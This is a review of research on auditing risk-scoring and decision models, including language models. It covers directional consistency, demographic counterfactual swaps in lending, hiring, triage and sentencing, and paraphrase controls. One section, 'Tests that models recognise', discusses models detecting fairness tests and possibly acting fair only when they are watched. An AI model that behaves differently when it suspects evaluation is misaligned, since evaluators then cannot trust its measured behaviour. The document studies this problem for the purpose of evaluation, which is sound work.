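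A model's accuracy in predicting outcomes was a poor guide to whether its risk estimates moved in the right direction. On the full notes, OpenBioLLM-70B predicted 82% of outcomes correctly, but its estimates moved in the right direction only 54.8% of the time, the lowest rate of the eight models. Phi4-14B predicted only about 28% of outcomes correctly but had the highest rate for direction, 73.1%. Only 7% of the patients died, so a model could reach 93% accuracy by predicting that everyone would survive.

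Not all of the changes in the wrong direction are serious. Several models barely changed their probabilities, and on the full notes an edit changed the predicted outcome only 4.4% of the time on average. Some of the expected directions are also debatable. The severity scale classes a systolic blood pressure of 90 to 119 as normal and 120 to 139 as high, so a rise from 92 to 125 counts as a deterioration, though a doctor might welcome it in a patient at risk of shock.

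Qu and Färber (2026), in *Vital Trace*, tested a system in which several copies of a language model follow a patient through intensive care, using written rules about which physiological changes signal deterioration or recovery. One copy predicts the risks, and another checks the predictions against the rules. When the researchers simulated improvements and deteriorations, the risks moved in the expected direction at least 79.2% of the time. Up to about a fifth of the responses went the wrong way, even though the test was fairly easy because the same rules guided the simulated changes.

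Both studies concern vital signs, and the models they tested are no longer among the strongest. Nobody appears to have repeated the bail test on a current model.

### Reversals in conventional risk models

Conventional statistical models make the same kind of error. Christakis and colleagues trained two simple models, a neural network and a decision tree, on the COMPAS data and wrote 12 rules that each should obey, including that more felonies should not lower the risk. Their program searched for counterexamples and found that the neural network broke seven rules and the decision tree broke six. Because the program was designed to find failures, these results don't show how often failures would affect ordinary defendants.

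*Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (Abbas, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a worse record lowered the predicted risk of bladder cancer returning. The study used the records of 435 patients in a British trial. Its main model was XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many small decision trees. For each patient, the researchers changed one fact to the next-worse value in the data and left the rest unchanged. Adding carcinoma in situ, a flat and aggressive form of early cancer, lowered the predicted risk in 90.2% of cases. Raising the tumour stage lowered it in 74.3%, by up to 21.8 percentage points. Logistic regression, a simpler method, produced similar errors.

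The usual checks didn't reveal the problem. The researchers trained a second version of the model that could not lower the risk when any of seven facts got worse. A common measure of accuracy is the probability that a model ranks a patient whose cancer returns above one whose cancer doesn't. It was 0.718 for the original and 0.723 for the corrected version, a difference well within chance. After a standard adjustment, the original model was also well calibrated. SHAP, a popular explanation tool, didn't reveal the problem either, because its usual chart ranks facts by how much they affect the score, not by whether they raise or lower it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) similarly argues that LIME, an explanation tool common in lending and hiring, can't reliably show people whether a decision about them broke a rule about which way a fact should push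 the result.

The corrected model met the rule largely by ignoring the facts that had caused violations. Tumour stage and carcinoma in situ fell to the bottom of its ranking of 18 facts, and the model lost no accuracy. Abbas and colleagues consider ignoring these facts safer than letting a worse value lower the risk. A developer can't readily make the same fix in a language model, which receives tumour stage as words in a sentence and not as a separate input that can be constrained.

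A formula's structure can also cause a reversal. In 2018 Britain introduced a scheme that ranks patients for liver transplants partly by how long each would survive without one. Researchers later found that predicted survival without a transplant could rise after a patient got cancer, which makes the patient's need look smaller. The score uses separate equations for patients with and without cancer, and nothing keeps their predictions consistent.

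Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, tested whether giving 1,000 simulated patients cancer lowered their predicted survival. They used three sets of assumptions about what else would change, and flagged a patient if predicted survival almost never fell under at least one set. They flagged 99.9% of patients under 39, 12% of those aged 40 to 59 and 74% of those over 60. Testing only the middle-aged patients would have greatly understated the problem.

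The same paper describes a failure that a direction test would miss. The team trained models to predict rearrest from 29,400 New York records. Of the people whom the models expected to reoffend, 17.3% would have received the same prediction even with no prior arrests. Extra crimes never lowered their predicted risk, so these cases would pass the test. Most of the effect came from age at release and a history of drug abuse.

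### Facts with no fixed direction

A direction test is reliable only if its assumption about which record is worse is correct. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) lists the expected direction for each fact in a model of loan defaults. More late payments should raise the risk, for example, and more income should lower it. More open loans should also raise the risk, but this rule customarily leaves out applicants with no loans. A lender may know little about such applicants, so moving from no loans to one could reasonably lower the risk.

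Other assumptions are open to dispute. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), a comparison of default models, assumes that a larger credit limit raises the risk of default. But lenders have reason to give the largest limits to borrowers they already trust, and those borrowers may default less often.

Fluri and colleagues designed their experiment around bail because they thought it would be plainly illogical to release someone for having a worse record. They were less sure about reoffending, since beyond some number of crimes, one more might conceivably be associated with a lower chance of another. When they asked about reoffending anyway, they found similar inconsistencies.

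### Risk with and without treatment

The hardest cases arise when a bad fact in someone's history has brought them extra help. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) describes a model that predicted deaths among pneumonia patients so that hospitals could treat those at low risk as outpatients. The model rated patients with asthma as low risk because doctors had treated them more aggressively, which had kept many of them alive. Sending these patients home because of their low scores would have deprived them of that care.

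Some invented figures show how this happens:

| | Share given intensive care | Deaths with it | Deaths without it | Deaths in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 90% | 5% | 20% | 6.5% |
| No asthma | 10% | 4% | 12% | 11.2% |

The last column averages the two death rates, weighted by the share of patients who received intensive care. For patients with asthma, it is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20%, or 6.5%. Asthma is dangerous with or without intensive care, but in the records, patients who have it die less often than patients without it.

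Zhang and Coston (2026) state the difference formally in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*. X is what is known about a person, and Y is the recorded outcome. A model trained on past records estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under the decisions people actually made. Someone deciding whether to intervene needs E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome if nobody intervenes. In the invented example, asthma lowers E[Y | X] from 11.2% to 6.5% and raises E[Y(0) | X] from 12% to 20%, so a direction test that expects asthma to raise the risk is correct only for E[Y(0) | X].

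Abbas and colleagues think the same process probably explains their bladder cancer results, because patients with more advanced disease plausibly received stronger treatment. In the trial, the cancer returned in 45.1% of patients at the lowest stage and 28.4% at the next, so the model had partly learned a real pattern. But this can't explain all of the results, because patients with more tumours relapsed more often, yet adding tumours lowered the model's predicted risk in 19.7% of cases.

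Treatment that begins after the prediction has a similar effect. *Prediction meets causal inference* gives the example of QRISK3, a British formula for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Its developers used data from people who weren't taking statins at the start and ignored whether they began later. The score therefore estimates the risk in a population where some people later start statins, rather than the risk for someone who never takes them.

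A prompt for a man's risk of attempting suicide in the next year usually doesn't specify whether he will receive follow-up care. The language model's estimate might be based on the care that often comes after an earlier attempt, or on no care at all. A lower score for a man with a past attempt is much harder to defend if the prompt specifies no further care. Testers can use both versions of the prompt and set the expected direction separately for each.

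Language models don't reliably estimate the risk without intervention when they write prediction programs. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predicting outcomes in child welfare, healthcare and employment. Without a hint, none of the six older models' programs for child welfare or healthcare estimated this risk. The five newer models, which the team tested in September 2026, did so in 23% of their responses on child welfare and 2% on healthcare. Many of their other responses mentioned the problem but didn't fix it in the code. When the prompt described how past decisions had affected the outcomes, the newer models nearly always wrote suitable code. A similar description might help when a model scores people directly, but that would need a separate test.

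## Experiments that change identity or social circumstances

A direction test requires a fact that makes a case worse. No race or gender is worse than another, so in most decisions a model's score should stay the same when they change. Housing, income, employment and education are harder to classify because they can affect what a person needs as well as how others judge that person.

The method comes from correspondence studies, in which social scientists send employers fictitious applications that differ only in details such as the applicant's name, and compare the replies. Researchers can give a language model thousands of such applications at little cost.

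### DiscrimEval and Claude 2.0

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) describes DiscrimEval, a set of test prompts that Anthropic published with results for its own model, Claude 2.0. The researchers had a language model draft 96 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to grant a visa or approve a mortgage, and kept 70 of them. Yes was always the good outcome for the person. They then gave Claude 2.0 each decision with every combination of nine ages from 20 to 100, three genders and five racial groups, which makes 9,450 prompts. A second version replaced the stated race and gender with a name, such as Jalen Washington.

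The team read the probability of a yes, p, directly from the model, by the same method that Cruz and colleagues used for census records, and converted it to log odds:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A group's discrimination score is roughly its average log odds of a yes minus the average for a 60-year-old White man. A score of +1 would raise the probability of a yes from 0.5 to 0.73, but from 0.95 to only 0.98. The two changes are the same size in log odds, so the score can still show an effect when the model was already likely to say yes.

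Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-White group over White men, and it was less favourable to people over 60 than to younger people. When names signalled race and gender, the effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Rewriting the prompts in other styles changed the size of the effects but not their direction. For example, emotional wording made them larger, and a formal bulleted list made them smaller.

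Adding a sentence to the prompt could remove most of the difference. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal, or that it should ignore the demographic details, lowered the average discrimination score to about 0.15. Its decisions still had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones, so it hadn't started giving everyone the same answer.

The age result is hard to interpret because the 70 decisions include military enlistment and organ transplants, and a model that is less willing to enlist a 90-year-old isn't obviously discriminating. The study also didn't compare the demographic edits with matched paraphrases, a gap that a later reanalysis of DiscrimEval addresses. Claude 2.0 is long out of date, and newer models may behave differently. In hiring tests, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that the racial gap reversed between GPT-3.5 and later models.

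Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found a pattern similar to Claude 2.0's in real job applications. They made eight versions of each of 801 applications for teaching jobs in Texas, changing names, pronouns and other signs of race or gender, and had eight models rate them. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to White ones. The team notes that a system that deleted every name before scoring would pass this test perfectly but could still penalise applicants for attending a historically Black college.

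### Swapping names and genders in emergency triage

Emergency nurses in the United States commonly rate each arriving patient from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (can safely wait). In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five language models rate patients from a Boston hospital's records. The records contain no names, so the researchers invented them. They then made 9,346 pairs of patient descriptions. Both descriptions in a pair had the same symptoms, vital signs, history and medication, but the second changed the patient's gender and used a new name typical of the same racial group.

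All five models changed their rating in at least 9.9% of pairs. To estimate how often answers change when the description doesn't, the researchers submitted 500 descriptions twice to Gemini 3 Flash at temperature zero. The two answers differed in 2 of the 499 usable pairs (0.4%). This check covered only one model and ran on a different server setup from the main Gemini test.

The experiment also includes a "blind" condition that estimates noise for all five models. The researchers removed name, age and gender from both versions and replaced "he" and "she" with "they". This should make the two versions identical, so any remaining difference in the ratings is noise.

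| Model | Flip rate, name and gender swapped | Flip rate, identity removed | Female-to-male ratio, name and gender swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Only Gemini and GPT-4.1 Nano changed their ratings clearly more often when the patients' gender differed than when nothing distinguished the two patients. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron changed theirs just as often in both cases, so their flip rates (12% for DeepSeek) are no evidence that they respond to gender. This comparison isn't perfect, because removing the patient's age may also make some cases harder to rate and the answers less steady. Young and Matthews instead read the middle column as a measure of how well blinding works, and conclude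 that it helps some models and not others.

The last column is better evidence of bias, because noise should affect both genders equally. It gives the number of pairs in which the woman was rated less urgent, divided by the number in which the man was. DeepSeek's ratio was 2.15, with the woman rated less urgent in about 8.2% of all pairs and the man in about 3.8%. With identity removed, the ratio was exactly 1.00. For patients with chest pain, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in only 10. Nemotron's ratings flipped far more often than DeepSeek's, but the rates in the two directions were nearly equal, at about 21.0% and 22.8%.

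In two models, the researchers also changed the name and the gender separately. In DeepSeek, replacing a name with another of the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, gave a balanced ratio of 1.02, while changing only the gender and pronouns gave 1.57. DeepSeek's bias therefore comes mainly from the stated gender, and a matching name strengthens it.

With Gemini, changing only the gender flipped 19.2% of ratings and changing only the name flipped 18.5%, but changing both flipped only 11.7%. The researchers suggest that a matching name and gender make the model's judgement more stable. However, the change of server could have caused many of the flips, because they ran the separate swaps on the second server setup but apparently compared them with original ratings from the first. DeepSeek ran on one setup throughout, which makes its results easier to trust.

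Instructions to be fair worked less reliably here than in DiscrimEval. Telling the models to ignore demographics reduced Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 but left DeepSeek's almost unchanged at 2.12. Mistral's flip rate rose from 12.7% to 34.3%, and GPT-4.1 Nano's from 9.9% to 38.1%.

### Two results from 2026 that seem to conflict

Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, had 18 models rate applicants for a loan, a job interview and a flat on a scale from 0 to 100. Within each setting, the prompts differed only in the applicant's stated gender, race, age group, citizenship and education. Each model rated all 32 combinations of these traits ten times per setting, for 17,280 ratings in all.

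White men without degrees had the lowest average in all three settings, and Black women with degrees had the highest. The gap was about three points for loans and three and a half for jobs and housing. Adding up the separate effects of gender, race and education gives almost the same figures:

| Effect on the rating, in points | Loan | Job interview | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
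| Black instead of White | 0.94 | 1.14 | 1.62 |
| Degree instead of no degree | 1.54 | 2.13 | 1.22 |
| Sum of the three | 3.01 | 3.64 | 3.56 |
| Gap between the two groups | 2.94 | 3.66 | 3.56 |

The models therefore show no sign of an extra penalty for the combination. White men without degrees come last because the separate effects of race, gender and education all count against them. Education has the largest effect for loans and job interviews, and an employer hiring an operations manager might reasonably consider it.

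Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, reached an apparently opposite result. They sent five models 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients, using names to signal race and gender. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applications. The main analysis compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men. These four comparisons, across three domains and three formats, gave 36 contrasts. If no real differences existed, about two would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. None of the contrasts was statistically significant after this correction.

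The two studies differ more on whether the race effect is statistically reliable than on its direction or size. In hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran found that models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than White ones on the 1-to-5 scale (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), or 1.2% of the scale's four-point range. Chupilkin's race effect for job interviews was 1.14 points out of 100, or 1.1% of the range. For loans, the effects were 1.1% and 0.9% of the range, respectively. These comparisons are rough because the models may use the two scales differently.

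The two studies also have different weaknesses. Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 basic profiles in each domain and never varied education, so they couldn't have found the effect of education, which was the largest for loans and jobs in Chupilkin's study. Chupilkin used one financial or career history per setting. For instance, every loan applicant earns $50,000 a year and has a credit score of 680. As in the experiments about Jane, thousands of ratings of one case can't show how much the effect varies from case to case.

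Pooling results from several models can also hide differences between them. In Chupilkin's loan test, most models rated Black applicants higher, but Claude Sonnet 5 rated them lower, so the average would mislead a bank that uses Claude Sonnet 5. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring ratings, two of the five models showed an advantage for Black applicants whose interval excluded zero before correction, while Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a very slight disadvantage. The pooled estimate also depends partly on which models the researchers chose. Leaving out Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it from 0.04 to 0.05 standard deviations.

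### How much a null result rules out

A study that finds no difference between groups may have been unable to detect one. To check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran added a difference of known size between groups to the emergency rankings and tested whether their analysis recovered it.

| Planted difference, in standard deviations | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
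| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected the two larger differences but couldn't distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The disputed demographic effects are about the size of those smaller differences.

Equivalence bounds give a more exact answer. Researchers decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check whether the whole 90% interval around their estimate lies within that margin. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from effects in an earlier study, which were 0.090 rating points and 0.067 places in a ranking. For hiring ratings, the interval ran from about 0.01 to 0.084 points, so it fell just inside the margin but excluded zero. Here "equivalent" means smaller than the earlier study's effect, which still allows a small advantage for Black applicants.

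The first results for hiring rankings were too imprecise to support a conclusion. After seeing them, the researchers collected 12,000 more ranked applications, which lowered the bound to 0.052 places. They didn't collect more data for loans or emergency patients, where a difference as large as the earlier study's could still have gone undetected.

### Stated attributes and names

Chupilkin's prompts explicitly describe an applicant as, for example, a young White man. A name is a weaker signal, and a model may not connect it with a group. Vohra and Ravikiran didn't check whether their models made that connection. Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to identify each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

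*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) also supports the idea that stating a group outright produces larger effects. It reports that most of the models tested showed less net bias with names than with explicit labels. This agrees with DiscrimEval's result for race and could explain part of the difference between the two 2026 studies.

The way a prompt signals a user's identity can also change the direction of a bias. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, ran 14.8 million prompts in which users asked for medical, salary or legal advice. The prompts signalled race through a name, a stated identity, dialect or earlier conversations. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals made a favourable answer more likely for Black users than for White users, and others made it less likely.

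The team also measured how each signal changed a model's answers across prompts. These changes had a correlation of about 0.98 when the same type of signal indicated a Black or a White user, but only about 0.66 when two types of signal indicated the same race. The models were responding more to the type of signal than to the race it indicated. A result about names therefore doesn't carry over to a clinical note that states the patient's ethnicity, or to a message written in dialect.

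### Rating, ranking and list position

Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), which gave 14 models requests for help with rent, medical bills or education costs. When the models rated requests one at a time, Asian applicants scored 0.05 points higher than White applicants on a 1-to-5 scale. When the models ranked several requests together, Asian applicants came 0.067 places lower. Both effects are small, but using only one format would lead to the opposite conclusion from using only the other.

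Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency care, and didn't find it. Unlike the earlier rankings, theirs allowed ties. When a model must rank nearly identical requests without ties, a slight bias or a tendency to favour one position may decide which request comes last. The ban on ties could therefore explain part of the original reversal.

List position did affect their rankings. The application at the top of the list gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 standard deviations for the largest demographic effect on the same outcome. The margin of error is too wide to be sure that position matters more than race or gender. But if an experiment usually listed White applicants first, the advantage of being first could look like racial bias, so the researchers placed each group in each position equally often.

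The available answers can also affect the result. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes four audits that reached different conclusions about the same family of decision models. One found no demographic effect and attributed this partly to a bonus for the first option and partly to a "don't know" option that accounted for many answers. When another audit removed the "don't know" option, the model gave confident answers that followed stereotypes.

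Vohra and Ravikiran also found that they had mistakenly assigned Black names to weaker applications in their hiring experiment. This made it look as if rewording the instructions had introduced a large bias, because Black applicants averaged 3.01 and White applicants 3.43 after the change. The same applications had averaged 2.96 and 3.39 under the original wording, and the effect of rewording disappeared when both groups had the same applications.

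### Tests that models recognise

A model might treat people equally only when it can tell that someone is testing it for bias. Lukk asked the 14 models to divide $10,000 between several applicants. When the requests were identical except for names that signalled race, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. When each applicant had a different story, the models almost never split the money equally, and the average gap between White and other applicants rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the obvious tests, but also notes that equal shares are the right answer to identical requests.

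Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models four applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models ranked these equally every time, just as they did when only race differed. An equal ranking therefore doesn't show that a model is hiding a racial preference.

The researchers also showed the models the requests and asked what each one was for. In one version, the models chose from a list that included a test of fairness, and in the other they answered in their own words.

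| Applications in the request | Chose "fairness test" from a list | Described a fairness test unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Varied, different races | 70% | 2% |
| Varied, no difference in race | 74% | 5% |

The requests in the last row weren't testing for racial bias, but models given a list of answers still chose that one 74% of the time. The models' own descriptions are probably a better guide, and by that measure the varied applications hid the test well. The models nearly always recognised the test when the applications were identical, so those results show little about how they would rank real applicants. Chupilkin's one-at-a-time prompts fall in between, because they hide the comparison but state race and gender in a way that real loan applications rarely do.

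### Facts that the law treats as irrelevant

The law largely settles which facts may count in court. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) used this to test 16 models on criminal cases from China. Legal experts listed 65 characteristics that shouldn't affect a sentence, including the defendant's sex, education and wealth, as well as the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers changed one characteristic at a time in up to 1,100 real case documents and asked each model for the prison term.

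The researchers left out cases where the law could make the characteristic relevant. A defendant's occupation shouldn't normally affect the sentence, for example, but it can matter in a bribery case. If those cases had been included, the test would have counted some warranted changes as bias.

At temperature zero, editing one of these facts changed the sentence in more than 15% of documents on average. Some of that could be noise, so the team also tested whether each edit consistently pushed sentences up or down. With 96 comparisons per model and a 10% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about ten positive results. Fourteen of the 15 models in this analysis had significantly more positive results than chance would explain. These counts don't measure how many months each fact added. Most of the models were also small or medium-sized.

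Raising the temperature to 1 made the sentences less consistent but reduced the number of significant biases. More random variation makes a steady bias harder to detect, so this reduction doesn't mean that the models became fairer.

Where the team could compare the models' biases with research on real courts, the two usually matched. Women tended to get shorter sentences, and people with rural household registration got longer ones. The level of the court was among the facts that most often affected the sentence. Higher courts handle more serious crimes, so in real records the court's level does predict a longer sentence. In the experiment, the crime stayed the same and only the court changed. A model that adds prison time in this case has learned a real pattern and applied it where it has no legal relevance. This may also explain why the models that came closest to the real sentences tended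 to show more bias. None came very close, with an average error of about 65 months.

### Circumstances that may bear on need

Medicine has no comparable list of facts that must never affect a decision. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) made 34 versions of each of 100 invented patients with digestive complaints. One version had no social or demographic label, and each of the others had a different one. Ten models answered four questions about every version, giving 136,000 answers. The questions covered the type of bowel disease, further tests, endoscopy and referral for mental health care.

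The clearest differences were in mental health referrals. The odds of a recommendation were 1.63 times as high for unhoused Black patients as for patients with no label, 1.49 times as high for low-income patients and 1.48 times as high for unemployed patients. Unhoused patients of other races also had higher odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if a model recommended a referral for 20% of unlabelled patients, odds 1.63 times as high would mean 29%, and odds 1.48 times as high would mean 27%.

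These differences could be bias, as the researchers treat them, or good care, depending on what the referral leads to. Someone who has just lost a job or a home may need the support a referral offers. But it would be harmful if the label led the model to attribute real bowel disease to stress and recommend fewer tests. To tell which is happening, researchers would need to check whether the patients who gained a referral also lost a recommendation for endoscopy. The study also compared each label with no label, so it can't separate the effect of being unemployed from the effect of mentioning employment at all. Some transgender patients also had higher odds of a referral, including 1.50 for Black transgender women, though their prompts included no lost job or home that could justify it.

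Medical need is a much weaker explanation for some other effects. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Omar and colleagues of nine models and 1,000 emergency cases. The models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients, even though the clinical information was the same. Income may affect whether a patient can pay for a scan, but it doesn't make the scan more useful.

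Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on emergency triage in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*. They told the models to ignore certain facts, including housing, insurance and neighbourhood income, then added one such fact at a time to descriptions of sick children. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, changed its urgency rating in 16% of comparisons, but in only 5.3% after extra training on triage cases. Larger models and medical models weren't consistently more stable.

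The list of facts to ignore also included recent hospital stays and concerns about safety at home. A child who was in hospital last month with a related complaint may be sicker than today's symptoms suggest. Changing the rating for that reason would break the instruction, but it might be the right medical judgement. If researchers count every change as bias, a model that ignores useful medical history would get the best score.

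People with the same need can also get different treatment depending on how it arose. In Lukk's experiment, applicants who needed money because of outside events, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those whose own choices had caused the problem. Applicants whose own choices were the cause received $691 more than those with a stigmatised cause, such as losing a job through drinking. Applicants in this last group received $795 more if they said they had started treatment. These differences are several times the $121 racial gap. They follow common human ideas about who deserves help, and Lukk questions whether a model should copy them.

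A test could check whether a model considers a circumstance only where it matters by describing the same patient with and without a home, then asking how urgent the patient's chest pain is and what the discharge plan should be. Homelessness doesn't make the same chest pain more or less urgent, so the urgency rating should stay the same. The discharge plan should change, because homelessness affects whether the patient can recover safely after leaving hospital.

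## Comparing a change of fact with a harmless rewording

Changing a fact about a person also changes the wording of the description, and a language model may react to the wording alone. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that researchers can't attribute a changed answer to a changed fact without knowing how often a harmless rewording also changes the answer.

Their leading example uses MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical questions. The team picked 919 questions that describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis, excluding any where gender mattered medically. When they swapped the gender terms, a small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers, or about 137. When they left the gender alone and reworded one sentence in each question, it changed 14.1%, or about 130. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the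 changes after the gender swap are not good evidence of gender bias.

The paper's abstract leaves out a less clear result from a larger version of the model, which changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording (p = 0.04). Gender may therefore have had a small effect of its own in that version. The smaller model is unreliable for both men and women, since rewording a sentence changed one in seven of its diagnoses.

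### Why an edit has two effects

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a conviction adds to a man's risk score. The description could say "He was convicted of assault in 2019", "He has a 2019 assault conviction" or "In 2019 a court found him guilty of assault". If the model gives a different score for each, "the effect of the conviction" isn't a single number. Any one edit produces a mixture:

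change in score = effect of the fact + effect of the wording

In statistics, "treatment variation irrelevance" is the assumption that every version of a treatment has the same effect. Yang and colleagues argue that language models violate it, because any fact given to a model has to be worded in some way, and different wordings can have different effects.

They describe three ways to deal with this in principle. Researchers can define the edit so tightly that the remaining variation doesn't matter, try many wordings and check that the effect persists, or estimate an average effect across wordings. They take a version of the last approach and ask whether changing the fact has a larger effect than rewording alone. Drug trials use placebos for a similar reason, since taking any pill can make patients feel different.

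### How the comparison works

The researchers first make the change of fact and measure what share of the text's word fragments it alters. They then ask another model, GPT-5.2, to paraphrase the original while altering the same share, to within half a percentage point. They allow up to 50 attempts and tell GPT-5.2 after each one how much it changed. If none is close enough, they keep the closest one that doesn't change too much.

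In one vignette, a 28-year-old woman's arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one of the vignette's 58 word fragments. The matched paraphrase also changes one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" before "intense ache".

Matching the amount of text altered matters because models change more of their answers when more of the text is reworded. The team asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, whether patients could look after themselves at home. The model changed 6% of its answers when paraphrases altered 5% of the text, and 14% when they altered 60%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a heavy rewrite would therefore make the model look less sensitive to gender than it is.

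A simpler control adds the same sentence to the start of every description: "A family member came with me to the appointment." However, this addition isn't matched in size to the edit that changes a fact. It also isn't perfectly neutral, because one of the questions asks whether the patient should visit a clinic, and someone with an appointment may already be at one.

The team also submits the unchanged text ten times, to find out how much the answers vary when nothing in the description changes.

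Some cases are borderline, and almost any edit can tip them. The main test therefore compares the two edits within each vignette:

D = size of change after the new fact − size of change after the paraphrase

t = average of D / (standard deviation of D / √n)

Here n is the number of vignettes. A large t means the new fact changed answers more than the paraphrase did, and by more than chance would easily explain.

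Yang and colleagues allow for the number of tests with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by that number. With 12 tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.05 / 12, or about 0.004.

### What each measure of change can miss

The simplest measure, the flip rate, misses any change that leaves the category the same, such as a rise from 0.30 to 0.45 in the probability that a man is "high risk".

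Jensen-Shannon divergence, or JSD, uses the model's probabilities directly. Suppose P gives the probability of each answer before the edit and Q gives it afterwards. M is the average of the two. Then:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

The sums run over the possible answers. JSD is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. It is 0.017 for the rise from 0.30 to 0.45 and also for a fall from 0.45 to 0.30, so it can't show whether a conviction made someone look more or less dangerous.

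The signed regression coefficient keeps the direction:

Δ = β × d + error

Δ is the score after the change of fact minus the score after the paraphrase. The researcher sets d to +1 when the edit adds a conviction and −1 when it removes one. The estimate of β is the average Δ, with the sign reversed for removals. If adding a conviction raises one person's score by 0.4 and removing one lowers another's by 0.6, the estimate is 0.5.

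This measure has the opposite weakness. If a conviction raised half the scores by two points and lowered the other half by two, β would be zero. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, found a similar problem in scores that researchers extract from a model's internal activity. For a score meant to measure what a restaurant review said about the service, rewriting only the comments about the food typically moved it by 25% of the gap between good and bad service. The signed average was 7%, because many of the changes cancelled out. Klein therefore reports both figures and compares them with the effect of replacing neutral words with synonyms.

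Flip rates can also miss a steady shift when answers vary from run to run, as Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) show in *Instability Floors*, a study of clinical decisions by language models. Suppose a model calls a man high risk in 50% of runs, and in 60% after an edit. Two runs on the original text disagree half the time. A run on the original and a run on the edited text also disagree half the time:

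0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5

The flip rate hasn't risen, even though the man's chance of a high-risk label has gone up by ten percentage points. The shift shows up in the direction of the flips, 60% of which go from low risk to high.

Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated 300 cases in which an edit raised the probability of an action by ten points. The average flip rate was 12.2%, barely above the 11.5% expected from noise. McNemar's test, which compares the number of flips in each direction, detected the shift in 94% of the simulations. When the edit raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test gave a positive result in only 5% of simulations.

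### The MedPerturb reanalysis

MedPerturb is a 2025 collection of clinical descriptions for testing how models respond to changes in a patient's gender or writing style. According to Yang and colleagues, the MedPerturb paper reported that these changes affected models more than they affected human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with paraphrases as a control.

The study used 100 descriptions, some summaries of cancer patients written by GPT-4 and others health questions from Reddit. Two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient, covering care at home, a visit to a clinic or emergency department, and the need for tests or a specialist. The four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added hesitant phrases such as "I think", or added "colourful" language such as exclamations.

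The team used five measures, including the flip rate and JSD. They tested each of four edits on three questions and two models with every measure, which made 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction, all for the colourful language edit on the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question.

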